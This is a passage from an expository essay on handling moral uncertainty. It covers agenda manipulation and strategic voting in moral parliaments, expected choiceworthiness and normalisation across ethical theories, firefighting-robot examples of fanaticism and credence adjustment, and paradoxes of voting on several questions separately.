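The delegates of T2 and T3 foresee all of this and still approve every proposal, because both theories rank z above w. Both also rank y above z, and y was in force at the start. The two groups could keep y by rejecting every proposal, but T2's delegates have no reason to reject the last one. If y were still in force in the last round, the official would propose x, T2's favourite, and T2's delegates would accept it. T3's delegates know this, so unless the two groups can bind themselves to a deal, the town gets the dominated plan.

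An earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), gives the general condition for a finite list of options with strict rankings. Given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets his favourite from any starting point if and only if, for every other option, there is one that both he and a majority prefer to it. It never takes more rounds than the number of options minus one. In the flood case, both the official and a majority prefer x to y, w to x and z to w.

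This condition typically fails when the options vary in only one or two respects, as in the tax case, and almost always holds when they vary in three or more. An official can therefore gain by attaching an extra issue to a simple question, even an issue that everyone considers settled. Ali and colleagues also find that the official's power depends on a deadline. Earlier research found that an official who sets the agenda has much less power when negotiations can continue indefinitely, so he has a motive to invent a deadline.

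A fixed agenda isn't a complete defence either. The limit that Shepsle and Weingast proved applies to amendment agendas, and *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that Congress and its committees often use other kinds. When an agenda setter can use every kind that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda influences the outcome more, even if voters think strategically.

### Who writes the motions

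In Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, each delegate casts one vote on the whole list of options in a motion, rather than voting on pairs. There is therefore no order to manipulate, but the choice of which options to list can still affect the result. Suppose the delegates don't bargain, each votes for her favourite of the listed plans, and the plan with the most votes wins.

| Plans in the motion | Winner |
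|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | w (0.40) |
| x, y, z | x (0.75) |
| w, y, z | y (0.60) |
| w, z | z (0.60) |

Whoever writes the motion can get any of the four plans chosen by leaving out others. If the motion lists only w and z, the delegates choose between seizing a farm and hiring the slower contractor, and most would rather hire the contractor.

Newberry and Ord propose using common sense and the usual norms of decision theory to choose motions, rather than including every possible one. This sensibly keeps the task manageable, but people relying on common sense may overlook an inconvenient option. Newberry and Ord also let delegates introduce new options during negotiation, which is a better safeguard. If the motion listed only w and z, every delegate would benefit from adding y, because y would win and every theory ranks it above z.

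But delegates can also add options to split the opposition. When the list contains w, y and z, y wins. If T1's delegates then add x, T2's favourite, T2's delegates switch from y to x. This lets w win with 0.40, which gives T1 its favourite and T2 the plan it ranks last. Open nominations therefore work best with a rule that compares every pair of options.

### Strategic voting and sincere delegates

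Delegates may also misrepresent how their theories rank the options. With the three original flood plans, x beat w under the Borda rule by 1.10 to 1.05, although T3 ranks x last. If T3's delegates pretended to rank w above y, then w, which T3 ranks above x, would score 1.30 and win.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that changing the voting rule won't remove this problem entirely. The theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and no single voter always decides the winner, there are situations in which a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

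Newberry and Ord reply that imagined delegates need not know everything that real ones would. They first use this idea for their lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The delegates bargain and vote as if the lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Real legislators would soon discover the deception, but we can stipulate that imagined ones don't. In a footnote, Newberry and Ord suggest that stipulating ignorance could also avoid the incentive to misrepresent preferences. The lottery already reduces that incentive, because a delegate who believes in it and has made no deal can't do better than vote for her favourite.

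The reply is convincing about the delegates, because a theory is not an agent and can't lie about its ranking. A person who uses the Borda rule can enter each ranking as she understands it. The remaining risk is that she misstates a ranking to get the result she wants, and stipulating that the delegates are ignorant doesn't prevent that.

The stipulation also has a drawback when the votes are pairwise. McKelvey's theorem assumes sincere delegates, and in the flood case such delegates end up with z. Delegates who know a fixed agenda in advance reject w and end up with x. A person who makes her delegates ignorant to prevent strategic voting therefore removes one of their defences against a bad agenda. She can avoid this trade-off by entering the rankings sincerely and working out the uncovered set instead of holding votes in sequence. There is then no order to exploit, although the list of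 options can still affect the result.

### Signs of a manipulated agenda

A bad agenda can arise by accident, so the following signs don't prove that anyone intended it.

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The winner never faced an option that dropped out earlier | Compare the winner with every other option |
| The winner entered the voting late | Rerun the votes in every order |
| Someone chooses new proposals after seeing each result, or sets a deadline without an outside reason | Fix the list and the order in advance, then work backwards from the last vote |
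| Each change brings its supporters a little and costs its opponents a lot | Vote directly between the final result and the starting point |
| The list omits some theory's favourite, or offers only two options | Add the missing options and compare all the pairs |

Rerunning the votes in every order by hand soon becomes impractical as options are added. Five options allow 60 orders and eight allow 20,160, but eight options have only 28 pairs, and the results for those pairs determine what happens in every order. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) shows that a computer can quickly check whether any order would make a given option win, under both amendment and successive agendas. In its experiments with real voting data, successful agenda control was very rare. This is mildly reassuring, though majority preferences may cycle less often in real electorates than among a few sharply opposed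 theories.

If the same option wins in every order, it must beat each of the others, because any option that beat it could eliminate it in the first vote. When the winners differ, the mayor should not treat them all as acceptable, since one may be a dominated plan. She still has to strike out z, and no order of voting gives her a reason to prefer one remaining plan to another.

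## Adding up scores instead of counting votes

The mayor of the flooded town still has three undominated plans, and counting votes doesn't determine which to choose. She could instead ask how much better each plan is than the others. Suppose her theories score the plans out of ten, and a point is worth the same in every theory.

| | T1 (0.40) | T2 (0.35) | T3 (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
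| w (divert the river) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5.0 |
| x (small wall) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| y (large wall) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 5.4 |
| z (large wall, slower contractor) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4.4 |

The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness picks the small wall, which has the highest total, and no order of voting can change that.

The rule never picks a dominated option and never cycles. The proof takes two lines:

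1. If every theory scores y above z, then each credence times y's score exceeds the same credence times z's score, so y's total is higher and z can't win.
2. The totals are ordinary numbers, so if A's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's.

If every credence is above zero, the first line also covers cases like Jane's dinner, where one option is better on some theories and equal on the rest.

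The first line assumes that a theory has the same credence whichever option the mayor is scoring. The second assumes that credences and scales stay the same from one decision to the next. Some proposed improvements to the rule drop one of these assumptions and lose the guarantee that depends on it.

Neither guarantee requires the exchange rate between theories to be correct. If a point on T3 were worth ten points on T1 or T2, the large wall would win with 27.9, and z would still score lower. But the choice among undominated plans depends on the rate. The large wall scores higher than the small one once a point on T3 is worth slightly more than one and a half points on T1 or T2.

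### Finding a common unit

The exchange rate between theories' scores is hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* warns that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight merely because its numbers are larger.

Converting units is easy when two theories measure the same thing, but rival theories often don't. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider a policy that halves average well-being and quadruples the population. Average utilitarianism forbids the policy and total utilitarianism requires it, but it isn't obvious whether the loss under the first theory is larger than the gain under the second.

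MacAskill and colleagues show that if we set the exchange rate using a case on which the two theories agree, the result depends heavily on which case we choose. Using a world with only one inhabitant gives average utilitarianism almost no influence on real decisions, as in Gustafsson's example, while using a world of 10^100 people gives it almost complete influence.

Even two theories about the same people's well-being can have no fixed exchange rate between their units. Suppose a prioritarian theory, which gives extra weight to the worse off, adds up the square roots of people's well-being, while utilitarianism adds up well-being itself. Raising someone from 0 to 4 is worth 2 on the prioritarian theory and 4 on utilitarianism. Raising someone from 64 to 100 is also worth 2 on the prioritarian theory, but 36 on utilitarianism. In the first case, one prioritarian unit equals 2 utilitarian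 units, and in the second it equals 18.

Some theories only rank options, so they have no scores to convert. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, points out that one can't multiply a place in a ranking by a probability. He surveys ways of combining theories with different structures and tentatively defends combining them in stages as the least bad option. A person first combines the theories that share a scale, then combines the result with the others by a cruder method.

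This can go wrong when credences change. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three options:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (ranking only) | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
| T2 (scores) | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T3 (scores) | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

T2 and T3 share a scale, and their combined ranking is C, then B, then A. This ranking has a weight of 5/9, so it defeats T1 under the Borda rule and C wins. Now suppose the person loses all confidence in T2, and the credences in T1 and T3 rise proportionally to 4/7 and 3/7. T1 now outweighs T3, and A wins. T2 ranks A first, yet A wins only after T2 has lost all its credence. MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively prefer a single-step procedure that gives each ranking its Borda points, rescales those points to have the same spread as the other theories' scores, and maximises the expected total.

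### Theories with enormous stakes

Even a common unit doesn't prevent fanaticism, in which a theory with little credence decides the outcome because its stakes are enormous. Szabo, Such and colleagues illustrate this in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) with a small firefighting robot in a burning residential building. The robot has time for only one room. Someone has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is an even chance that they are still inside.

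| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though utilitarianism, which favours going left, has 99 per cent of the credence. It would go left only if utilitarianism had about 99.99 per cent.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the scores are accurate. If leaving the collapsed person is 9,000 times as serious on one theory as the wrong choice is on the other, a 1 per cent chance that the first theory is right deserves attention, just as a 1 per cent chance of a fatal side effect does. But Szabo and colleagues describe the deontological scores as a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation. Those scores could as easily have been a hundred times smaller, so they are a weak reason to overrule 99 per cent of one's credence.

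Infinite scores cause worse problems. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who can save lives by telling a lie. He has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the total expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the people die is infinitely wrong, so the total for honesty is minus infinity too. If he also gives some credence to theories on which either choice is infinitely right, the totals are undefined and the rule recommends nothing. Infinite scores also undermine part of the guarantee against domination. If two options both score minus infinity on one theory, their totals are equal even when every other theory ranks the same one higher.

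MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that this problem isn't special to ethics, since a small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble when we are uncertain about facts. That is true, but it doesn't help Doug. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as mere rankings, or reconsidering the exchange rate. A version of utilitarianism could be scaled to match absolutism on the badness of a lie instead of the value of saving a life. Under absolutism, not lying would still be infinitely more important than saving a life, but only because saving a life would have infinitesimal value. In their example, Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This gives a sensible answer, but by the same mechanism as before, since a view with about 0.01 per cent of Doug's credence now determines what he should do.

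Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with the credence-weighted median score, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. They prove that the median isn't fanatical at all. But with only two theories, the median follows the one with more credence, so a person with 0.51 credence in P would pass up the hedge that scores 90 under both P and Q.

### Giving every theory the same spread

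The usual remedy for missing exchange rates is to normalise the scores, which means rescaling them so that they have the same spread on every theory. Range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed, makes the distance between the best and worst options the same on every theory. In the earlier case, A, B and C scored 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, so range normalisation divides the second theory's scores by ten. With equal credence in both theories, B then averages 9 and A and C each average 5, whereas the Borda rule produced a tie.

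Variance normalisation rescales each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean score. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the best way to give equally credible theories "equal say" when their scores are incomparable. They treat a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest point where all the scores are equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories have equal say when their variances are equal.

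They also argue that range normalisation can bring fanaticism back. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that sorts almost every act into fully right or fully wrong. Her remaining credence is in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If she equalises the theories' ranges over all possible choices, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as that outcome is on the utilitarian one. She then mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001 per cent. Equalising the variance reduces absolutism's influence, because a theory that places nearly everything at one extreme or the other has an unusually large variance for its range.

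*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, points out a weakness in using variance too. Duplicating an option, or adding distinctions that every theory considers irrelevant, such as the colour of ink in a proposal, can change a theory's variance but not its range. The post calls range normalisation the dumbest of the methods but finds that it has the best formal properties.

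### A bad option that changes the winner

Both methods share a fault if a person normalises only over the options in front of her. Suppose she has a credence of 0.55 in T1, which scores a at 1 and b at 0, and 0.45 in T2, which scores a at 0 and b at 1. Both ranges are already 1, so a wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Then a third option, c, becomes available, which T1 scores at −9 and T2 at 0.

| | T1's score | T1 after normalising | T2's score | T2 after normalising | New total |
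|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.550 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| c | −9 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

Now b wins by 0.945 to 0.55, although no theory ranks c above a or b. The new option increases T1's range from 1 to 10, so T1's preference for a over b counts a tenth as much as before. Variance normalisation also switches to b, because T1's variance rises to about 20 while T2's falls slightly.

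Neither theory's comparison of a and b has changed, and the person's credences are the same. One could defend the switch by saying that c shows how small the difference between a and b is according to T1, but c was just as terrible according to T1 before it was available.

Striking out dominated options before normalising would help here, since both theories rank c below b, but it wouldn't always work. If T2 scored c at 1.1, c would be T2's favourite and nothing would dominate it, but b would still beat a, by about 0.90 to 0.55. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that when scales are chosen afresh for each set of options, every way of normalising that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one theory a dictator has this dependence on other options.

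Normalising within each decision also brings back majority cycles. When there are only two options, equalising the spread gives every theory the same gap between them, so each option's total depends only on the credence in the theories that favour it. The sizes of the gaps in the mayor's original scores then no longer matter, and her comparisons become the same majority votes that led her to z, the slower contractor. A series of comparisons can therefore end in a dominated option even though no single comparison selects one.

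Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical method of normalising within separate decisions can produce cycles. They prefer to fix the scales once, over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely she was to face them. With fixed scales, both lines of the proof hold again. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues, two of whom also worked with Cotton-Barratt, lean towards normalising within each decision, because nobody can work out the spread of a theory's scores over every possible choice. For someone with a series of related decisions, a rough fixed scale seems the better compromise. A hospital, for example, could list the kinds of case it expects and normalise over those.

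### Credences that change with the action

The first line of the proof can also fail if a theory's credence depends on which option the person is scoring. Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose allowing this in *Accounting for Context*. They consider AI systems whose credence in a theory is the share of survey respondents who favour it. The surveys ask about simplified scenarios, but the system acts in situations where a theory may be a poor guide to some actions. For example, a utilitarian calculation is less reliable when the system lacks the time or computing power to predict the consequences, as is a fixed rule in a situation that the rule's makers didn't foresee.

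Szabo and Modgil define the following:

- A *credence profile* gives each action its own set of credences, which sum to 1.
- A *contextual feature* gives each pair of an action and a theory a number above 0 and no higher than 1. A low number means that the theory is a poor guide to that action.
- An *adjustment function* turns the original credences and the contextual features into a credence profile. One of their two functions multiplies each credence by the features, and the other takes the smallest of these numbers. Both then rescale the results to sum to 1.
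- The *weak Pareto principle* is the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem, applied to scores.

This principle rules out dominated options, but it can fail when the credences in the theories differ between options. Suppose t1 scores a at 2 and b at 1, while t2 scores a at 10 and b at 9. Suppose also that the credences in t1 and t2 are 0.9 and 0.1 for a, but 0.1 and 0.9 for b.

- Total for a: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8
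- Total for b: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

Both theories prefer a, but b wins by 8.2 to 2.8. If the same credences were used for both actions, a would win by 1 (2.8 to 1.8 with a's credences, and 9.2 to 8.2 with b's). Action b wins only because it is scored mostly by the theory with the higher numbers.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules. The rule must be *inter-theoretically responsive*, meaning that whenever the score theory u gives a is higher than the score theory v gives b, a beats b under some credence profile. The adjustment function must be *context-surjective*, meaning that for any starting credences and any credence profile, some context turns the first into the second. When both conditions hold, the rule and the adjustment function together violate the weak Pareto principle.

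The proof takes two actions, a and b, such that every theory prefers b to a, but u's score for a is higher than v's score for b. There is a credence profile under which action a wins, by responsiveness, and a context that produces that profile, by surjectivity. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is responsive because a person can put nearly all the credence for a on u and nearly all the credence for b on v. Both adjustment functions are context-surjective.

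### The robot in the hospital

In Szabo and Modgil's example, the robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin, which many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. The right room holds an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences. Because the robot predicts a long blockade, the left room scores 1 under this theory and the right room scores 0. A two-level theory uses moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. Its rule in favour of saving lives gives the right room a score of 3, but its calculation about the insulin gives the left room a 4.

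The original credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory. The robot has little computing power, so every score that rests on a calculation gets a reliability of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room, which rests on a rule, gets a reliability of 1.

| | Credence in act utilitarianism | Credence in the two-level theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 |
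| Right room | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories score the insulin higher.

Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where, on their account, women had the higher admission rate in each department but men had the higher rate overall, because women more often applied to departments that admitted few applicants. The example with t1 and t2 has the same arithmetic. If one department admits 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men who apply, another admits 100 and 90 per cent, and nine tenths of women apply to the first while nine tenths of men apply to the second, the overall rates are 28 per cent for women and 82 per cent for men.

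### Whether the reversal is a defect

Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the weak Pareto principle is "not problematic" here. The comparison with Berkeley explains how the reversal arises but hardly justifies it. At Berkeley, the overall figures were misleading about how departments treated women, and the figures for each department corrected this. By analogy, a person should trust the comparisons within each theory, which all favour the insulin.

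An option that is better in every case can still be the wrong choice if choosing it changes how likely each case is. A student may prefer not to study whether she is going to pass or fail, but she should study if it makes passing more likely. The robot's choice of room doesn't change which ethical theory is true, so whichever of the two is true, the left room is better by that theory's scores.

The method also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the left room gets 1 and the right room 0. The theory's preference is as strong as before, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. Under fixed credences, such a shift changes nothing. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore needs theories that share a zero as well as a unit. Szabo and colleagues assumed this in the earlier paper on fanaticism, but it is a strong assumption, since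 the theories may not even share a unit.

The best case for the reversal is that the theories haven't really agreed. Both scores for the insulin depend on the robot's forecast of a long blockade, but Szabo and Modgil stipulate that a more thorough analysis would have predicted that the blockade would probably end fairly soon. So the robot's estimates favour the left room on both theories, but the theories might favour the right room given the facts. It can be sensible to override a unanimous estimate when it depends on a single poor forecast.

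But the robot could act on that doubt by correcting the scores instead of the credences. Suppose it gives the blockade a 0.4 chance of lasting, and that if the blockade ends, the left room scores −1 under act utilitarianism and 0 under the two-level theory.

| | If the blockade lasts (0.4) | If it ends (0.6) | Expected score for the left room | Score for the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
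| Two-level theory | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 3 |

The right room now ranks higher under both theories, so the robot saves the patient without overriding either of them. This also uses the doubt about the forecast more directly than the adjusted credences did. In Szabo and Modgil's version, both theories are equally unreliable about the left room, so rescaling the credences to sum to 1 brings them back to 0.6 and 0.4, and the doubt doesn't change the left room's total.

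Correcting the scores requires a probability for the blockade, and a robot with little computing power may not have a good one. Szabo and Modgil define two ways to adjust credences, but they don't claim that people should use either, and they leave the choice of method to future research. An adjustment might still be a useful shortcut, provided that the robot rechecks the forecast before acting whenever the result reverses a unanimous ranking.

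## Deciding several questions one at a time

People often have several questions to settle. Each answer can look reasonable on its own even when the combination is the worst one available according to every theory.

Suppose a hospital plans to test a new drug on emergency patients and is considering three safeguards: an outside board that can stop the trial, a consent interview with each patient, and a fund to compensate anyone the drug harms. Each safeguard delays the trial. Under utilitarianism (T1), once the board is in place, the other two aren't worth the delay, because the board prevents most of the harm. Under the rights-based theory (T2), the same is true of the interview, because patients who knowingly agreed to the risks have no complaint. Under the contractualist theory (T3), it is true of the fund, because the fund leaves nobody with an uncompensated burden. But if a theory's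 preferred safeguard is missing, the other two become valuable under that theory as substitutes.

| Safeguards kept | T1 (0.40) | T2 (0.35) | T3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, interview and fund | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Board and interview | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Board and fund | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Interview and fund | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Board only | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Interview only | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Fund only | 3 | 3 | 10 |
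| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital votes on each safeguard separately, and each theory's delegates vote for the answers in its favourite package. Only T1 supports the board, so the board loses by 0.60 to 0.40. The interview loses by 0.65 to 0.35 and the fund by 0.75 to 0.25. The trial goes ahead with no safeguards, which every theory ranks last.

Any of the other seven packages would have been better on all three theories. Keeping the board and the interview would beat every other package in a pairwise vote. If the points are comparable across theories, that package also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 8.25.

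### Three related paradoxes

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker 1998) shows that when people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. At the hospital, nobody voted to drop all three safeguards. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found the same pattern in Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions and none of about 1.8 million ballots matched the winning combination.

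That result is less alarming than it sounds, since 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations of answers. The results for three of the questions, all environmental bond issues, are more telling. Fewer than 6 per cent of ballots matched the winning combination of yes to two and no to the other, while 26 per cent were marked yes to all three and 25 per cent no to all three. But the ballots don't show how voters would have ranked the combinations they didn't vote for. A good hedge may also be nobody's first choice, so a lack of direct votes is only a reason to examine the combination more closely.

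Brams and colleagues also explain that such packages win because separate majority votes always select the package that matches the ballots on the most answers in total. The package that drops every safeguard matches each theory on two of the three answers, and no other package matches as many on average. But this count treats every answer as equally important and independent of the others, and neither assumption holds in the hospital case.

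Majority cycles are a special case of this paradox. In the flood case, majorities rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but no theory gives all three rankings. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) notes more generally that when majorities accept an inconsistent set of answers, as in the doctrinal paradox, no consistent voter can have given all of those answers.

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described a different problem in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). In Anscombe's paradox, most voters are on the losing side of most of the votes. The hospital case isn't an example, because the outcome matches each theory's verdict on two safeguards. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters, who can be replaced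 by five theories with 0.20 credence each. Two theories support yes on all three questions, and each of the other three supports yes on a different question and no on the rest. Every question passes by 0.60 to 0.40, yet the last three theories, which together have 0.60 of the credence, each disagree with the result on two of the three questions.

Ostrogorski's paradox concerns votes between whole packages of answers. If one party promised yes to all three questions, another promised no to all three, and each theory counted toward the party that matched more of its answers, the "no" party would win by 0.60 to 0.40, even though the majority answer to every question is yes. Baharav and colleagues define the paradox more broadly, as any case in which the package of majority answers loses a vote to some other package. Anscombe's paradox is the special case in which it loses to its exact opposite.

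Neither paradox proves that the package of majority answers is a mistake. In the five-theory example, two theories rank the package first, so it is not dominated. Anscombe's paradox also can't occur when the majorities on the different questions average at least three quarters. This is Carl Wagner's rule of three-fourths, which *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes. The paradox occurs only if more than half of the voters agree with fewer than half of the results. Even if everyone else agreed with all of the results, average support would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, which is three quarters.

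*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports Laffond and Lainé's result that the paradox also can't occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41 per cent of the questions. Many choices between versions of one theory would meet this condition, but a choice between utilitarianism and a theory of rights probably wouldn't. Both conditions count every question equally, which ethical theories rarely do.

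### Whether one answer depends on another

A theory's views are separable if its preferred answer to each question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) gives the example of a voter whose least preferred outcome is a new stadium with no team to play in it. If she doesn't know whether the team is coming, it is unclear how she should vote on the stadium. T1's delegates have the same difficulty at the hospital. They vote against the interview because they assume the board will survive, but it doesn't.

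According to *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023), what voters want on one issue more often than not doesn't depend on how other issues are decided, even when the issues are related. Preferences about safeguards are less likely to be independent in this way, because people often adopt several safeguards so that one will work if another fails.

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when views are not separable, majority voting can select a package that is worse for everyone than every other package, as happens at the hospital. They find that voting on the questions in sequence prevents this. Suppose the hospital votes on the board first and announces each result before the next vote. T2 and T3 reject the board. T1's delegates now want both of the remaining safeguards, so the interview passes by 0.75 to 0.25 and the fund by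 0.65 to 0.35.

If the delegates don't look ahead, however, the hospital loses whichever safeguard they vote on first. It keeps the board and the fund if the interview comes first, and the board and the interview if the fund does. If the delegates work backwards from the last vote, they end up with the board and the interview whatever the order.

Taking the questions in a good order can sometimes remove the difficulty. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) describes preferences that fit a fixed order of questions, meaning that a voter's preferred answer to each question depends only on the answers before it. If a voter would welcome the team either way but wants the stadium only if the team comes, the council should vote on the team first. At the hospital, each theory's views fit an order that starts with its own preferred safeguard, so no single order suits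 all three.

### Dominated packages with independent answers

When views are separable, majority voting can select a dominated package, but not one that every theory ranks last. At least one theory must have voted for one of the winning answers, and that theory would consider the package worse with that answer reversed.

Suppose now that the safeguards are not substitutes. Under each theory, keeping its preferred safeguard adds 5 points and keeping either of the others subtracts 1, whatever else the hospital keeps. The votes go as before, so all three safeguards are dropped and the result scores 0 under every theory, although keeping all three would have scored 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. This happens because, in each vote, the two theories under which dropping the safeguard avoids a 1-point loss outvote the one under which it forgoes a 5-point gain.

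Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, give an example with the same structure, in which three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief. They prove that the problem extends to other rules that, like majority voting, answer each question using only the voters' rankings of the answers to that question. If there are at least three questions, or two questions with at least three possible answers to one of them, the only such rule that never selects a dominated package is a dictatorship.

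If two yes-or-no questions are each decided by simple majority, and no theory's preferred answer to one depends on the answer to the other, the result is some theory's favourite package. The two majorities overlap, so at least one theory supports both winning answers. This is not guaranteed if the questions have different thresholds. Suppose theory P (0.60) favours two reforms and theory Q (0.40) opposes both. The first reform needs a simple majority and the second needs 0.70, so only the first passes. If P gives more weight to the second reform and Q objects more strongly to the first, both theories rank adopting only the second above adopting only the first. An ethics committee that requires a larger majority for some decisions than for others could reach this kind of result.

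The winning package can be bad for every voter as well as dominated. In one of Benoît and Kornhauser's examples, voters with separable preferences face two questions with three possible answers each, and the winning package ranks seventh out of nine for every voter. They also report that plurality voting on each question never selects a dominated package if all voters rank the questions in the same order of importance and each cares more about getting her first choice on a question than about all the less important questions combined. The hospital's theories disagree about the order of importance, so this result doesn't cover them.

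In the separable version, a rule that adds up scores gives the same answer whether the hospital considers the safeguards together or one by one. The board's expected gain is 0.40 × 5 − 0.60 × 1 = 1.4, the interview's is 1.1 and the fund's is 0.5, so the hospital keeps all three either way. The answers match because each theory's total is the sum of its scores on the separate questions and the exchange rate between theories doesn't change. In the original version, the safeguards are substitutes, so the interview's score depends on which others the hospital keeps.

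### Gustafsson's argument about plans

If credences are fixed, Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem seems to favour My Favourite Theory, which follows one theory on every question. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) also recommended the rule because it prescribes consistent choices over time. But credences change, and the counterexamples that led Gustafsson to abandon the rule depend on such changes.

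Suppose a charity's trustee has 0.5 credence in each of two maximising theories, P and Q. She knows that a forthcoming paper contains a new argument for one of them, and thinks it equally likely to support either. The argument will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option and a bold one, and the bold option she is offered will depend on which theory the argument supports.

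| Situation | Option | Value on P | Value on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument favours P (credences 0.6 and 0.4) | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| The argument favours Q (credences 0.4 and 0.6) | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold option in both situations, because on the theory she favours in each, the bold option scores 5 and the safe one scores 4.

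To evaluate this plan on P, she needs the probability that the argument will favour P if P is true. She has a 0.5 chance of seeing an argument for P, and a credence of 0.6 in P if she does, so the probability that she sees one and P is true is 0.3. Dividing this by her present credence in P, 0.5, gives 0.6. The bold plan's expected value on P is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Playing safe whichever way the argument points has a value of 4. The figures for Q are the same by symmetry.

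| Plan | Expected value on P | Expected value on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always safe | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Bold only if the argument favours P | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Bold only if the argument favours Q | 2.8 | 4.6 |

So before the paper appears, the trustee knows that following her favourite theory will commit her to a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories. If P is true, the bold plan gains 1 point with probability 0.6 and loses 3 with probability 0.4. The new argument would have to move her credence by more than 0.25 for the expected gains to outweigh the expected losses. She can work this out without comparing a point on P with a point on Q.

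Several other rules fail in the same way:

- My Favourite Option picks the bold option in each situation, because it is 60 per cent likely to be right.
- The Borda rule gives the bold option 0.6 points and the safe option 0.4.
- Range and variance normalisation also pick the bold option, because with only two options they amount to a majority vote.

The uncovered set also contains only the bold option, which wins a pairwise vote by 0.60 to 0.40.

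The trustee's options depend on which argument she reads, which may seem suspicious. Gustafsson gives a longer example without this dependence. After she reads the argument, a separate coin toss determines which of two choices she faces. In one, the bold option scores 7 on P and 1 on Q. In the other, it scores 1 on P and 7 on Q. The safe option always scores 6 on both. Following the favoured theory now means choosing the bold option only when it scores 7 on that theory. With the same shift of 0.1, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

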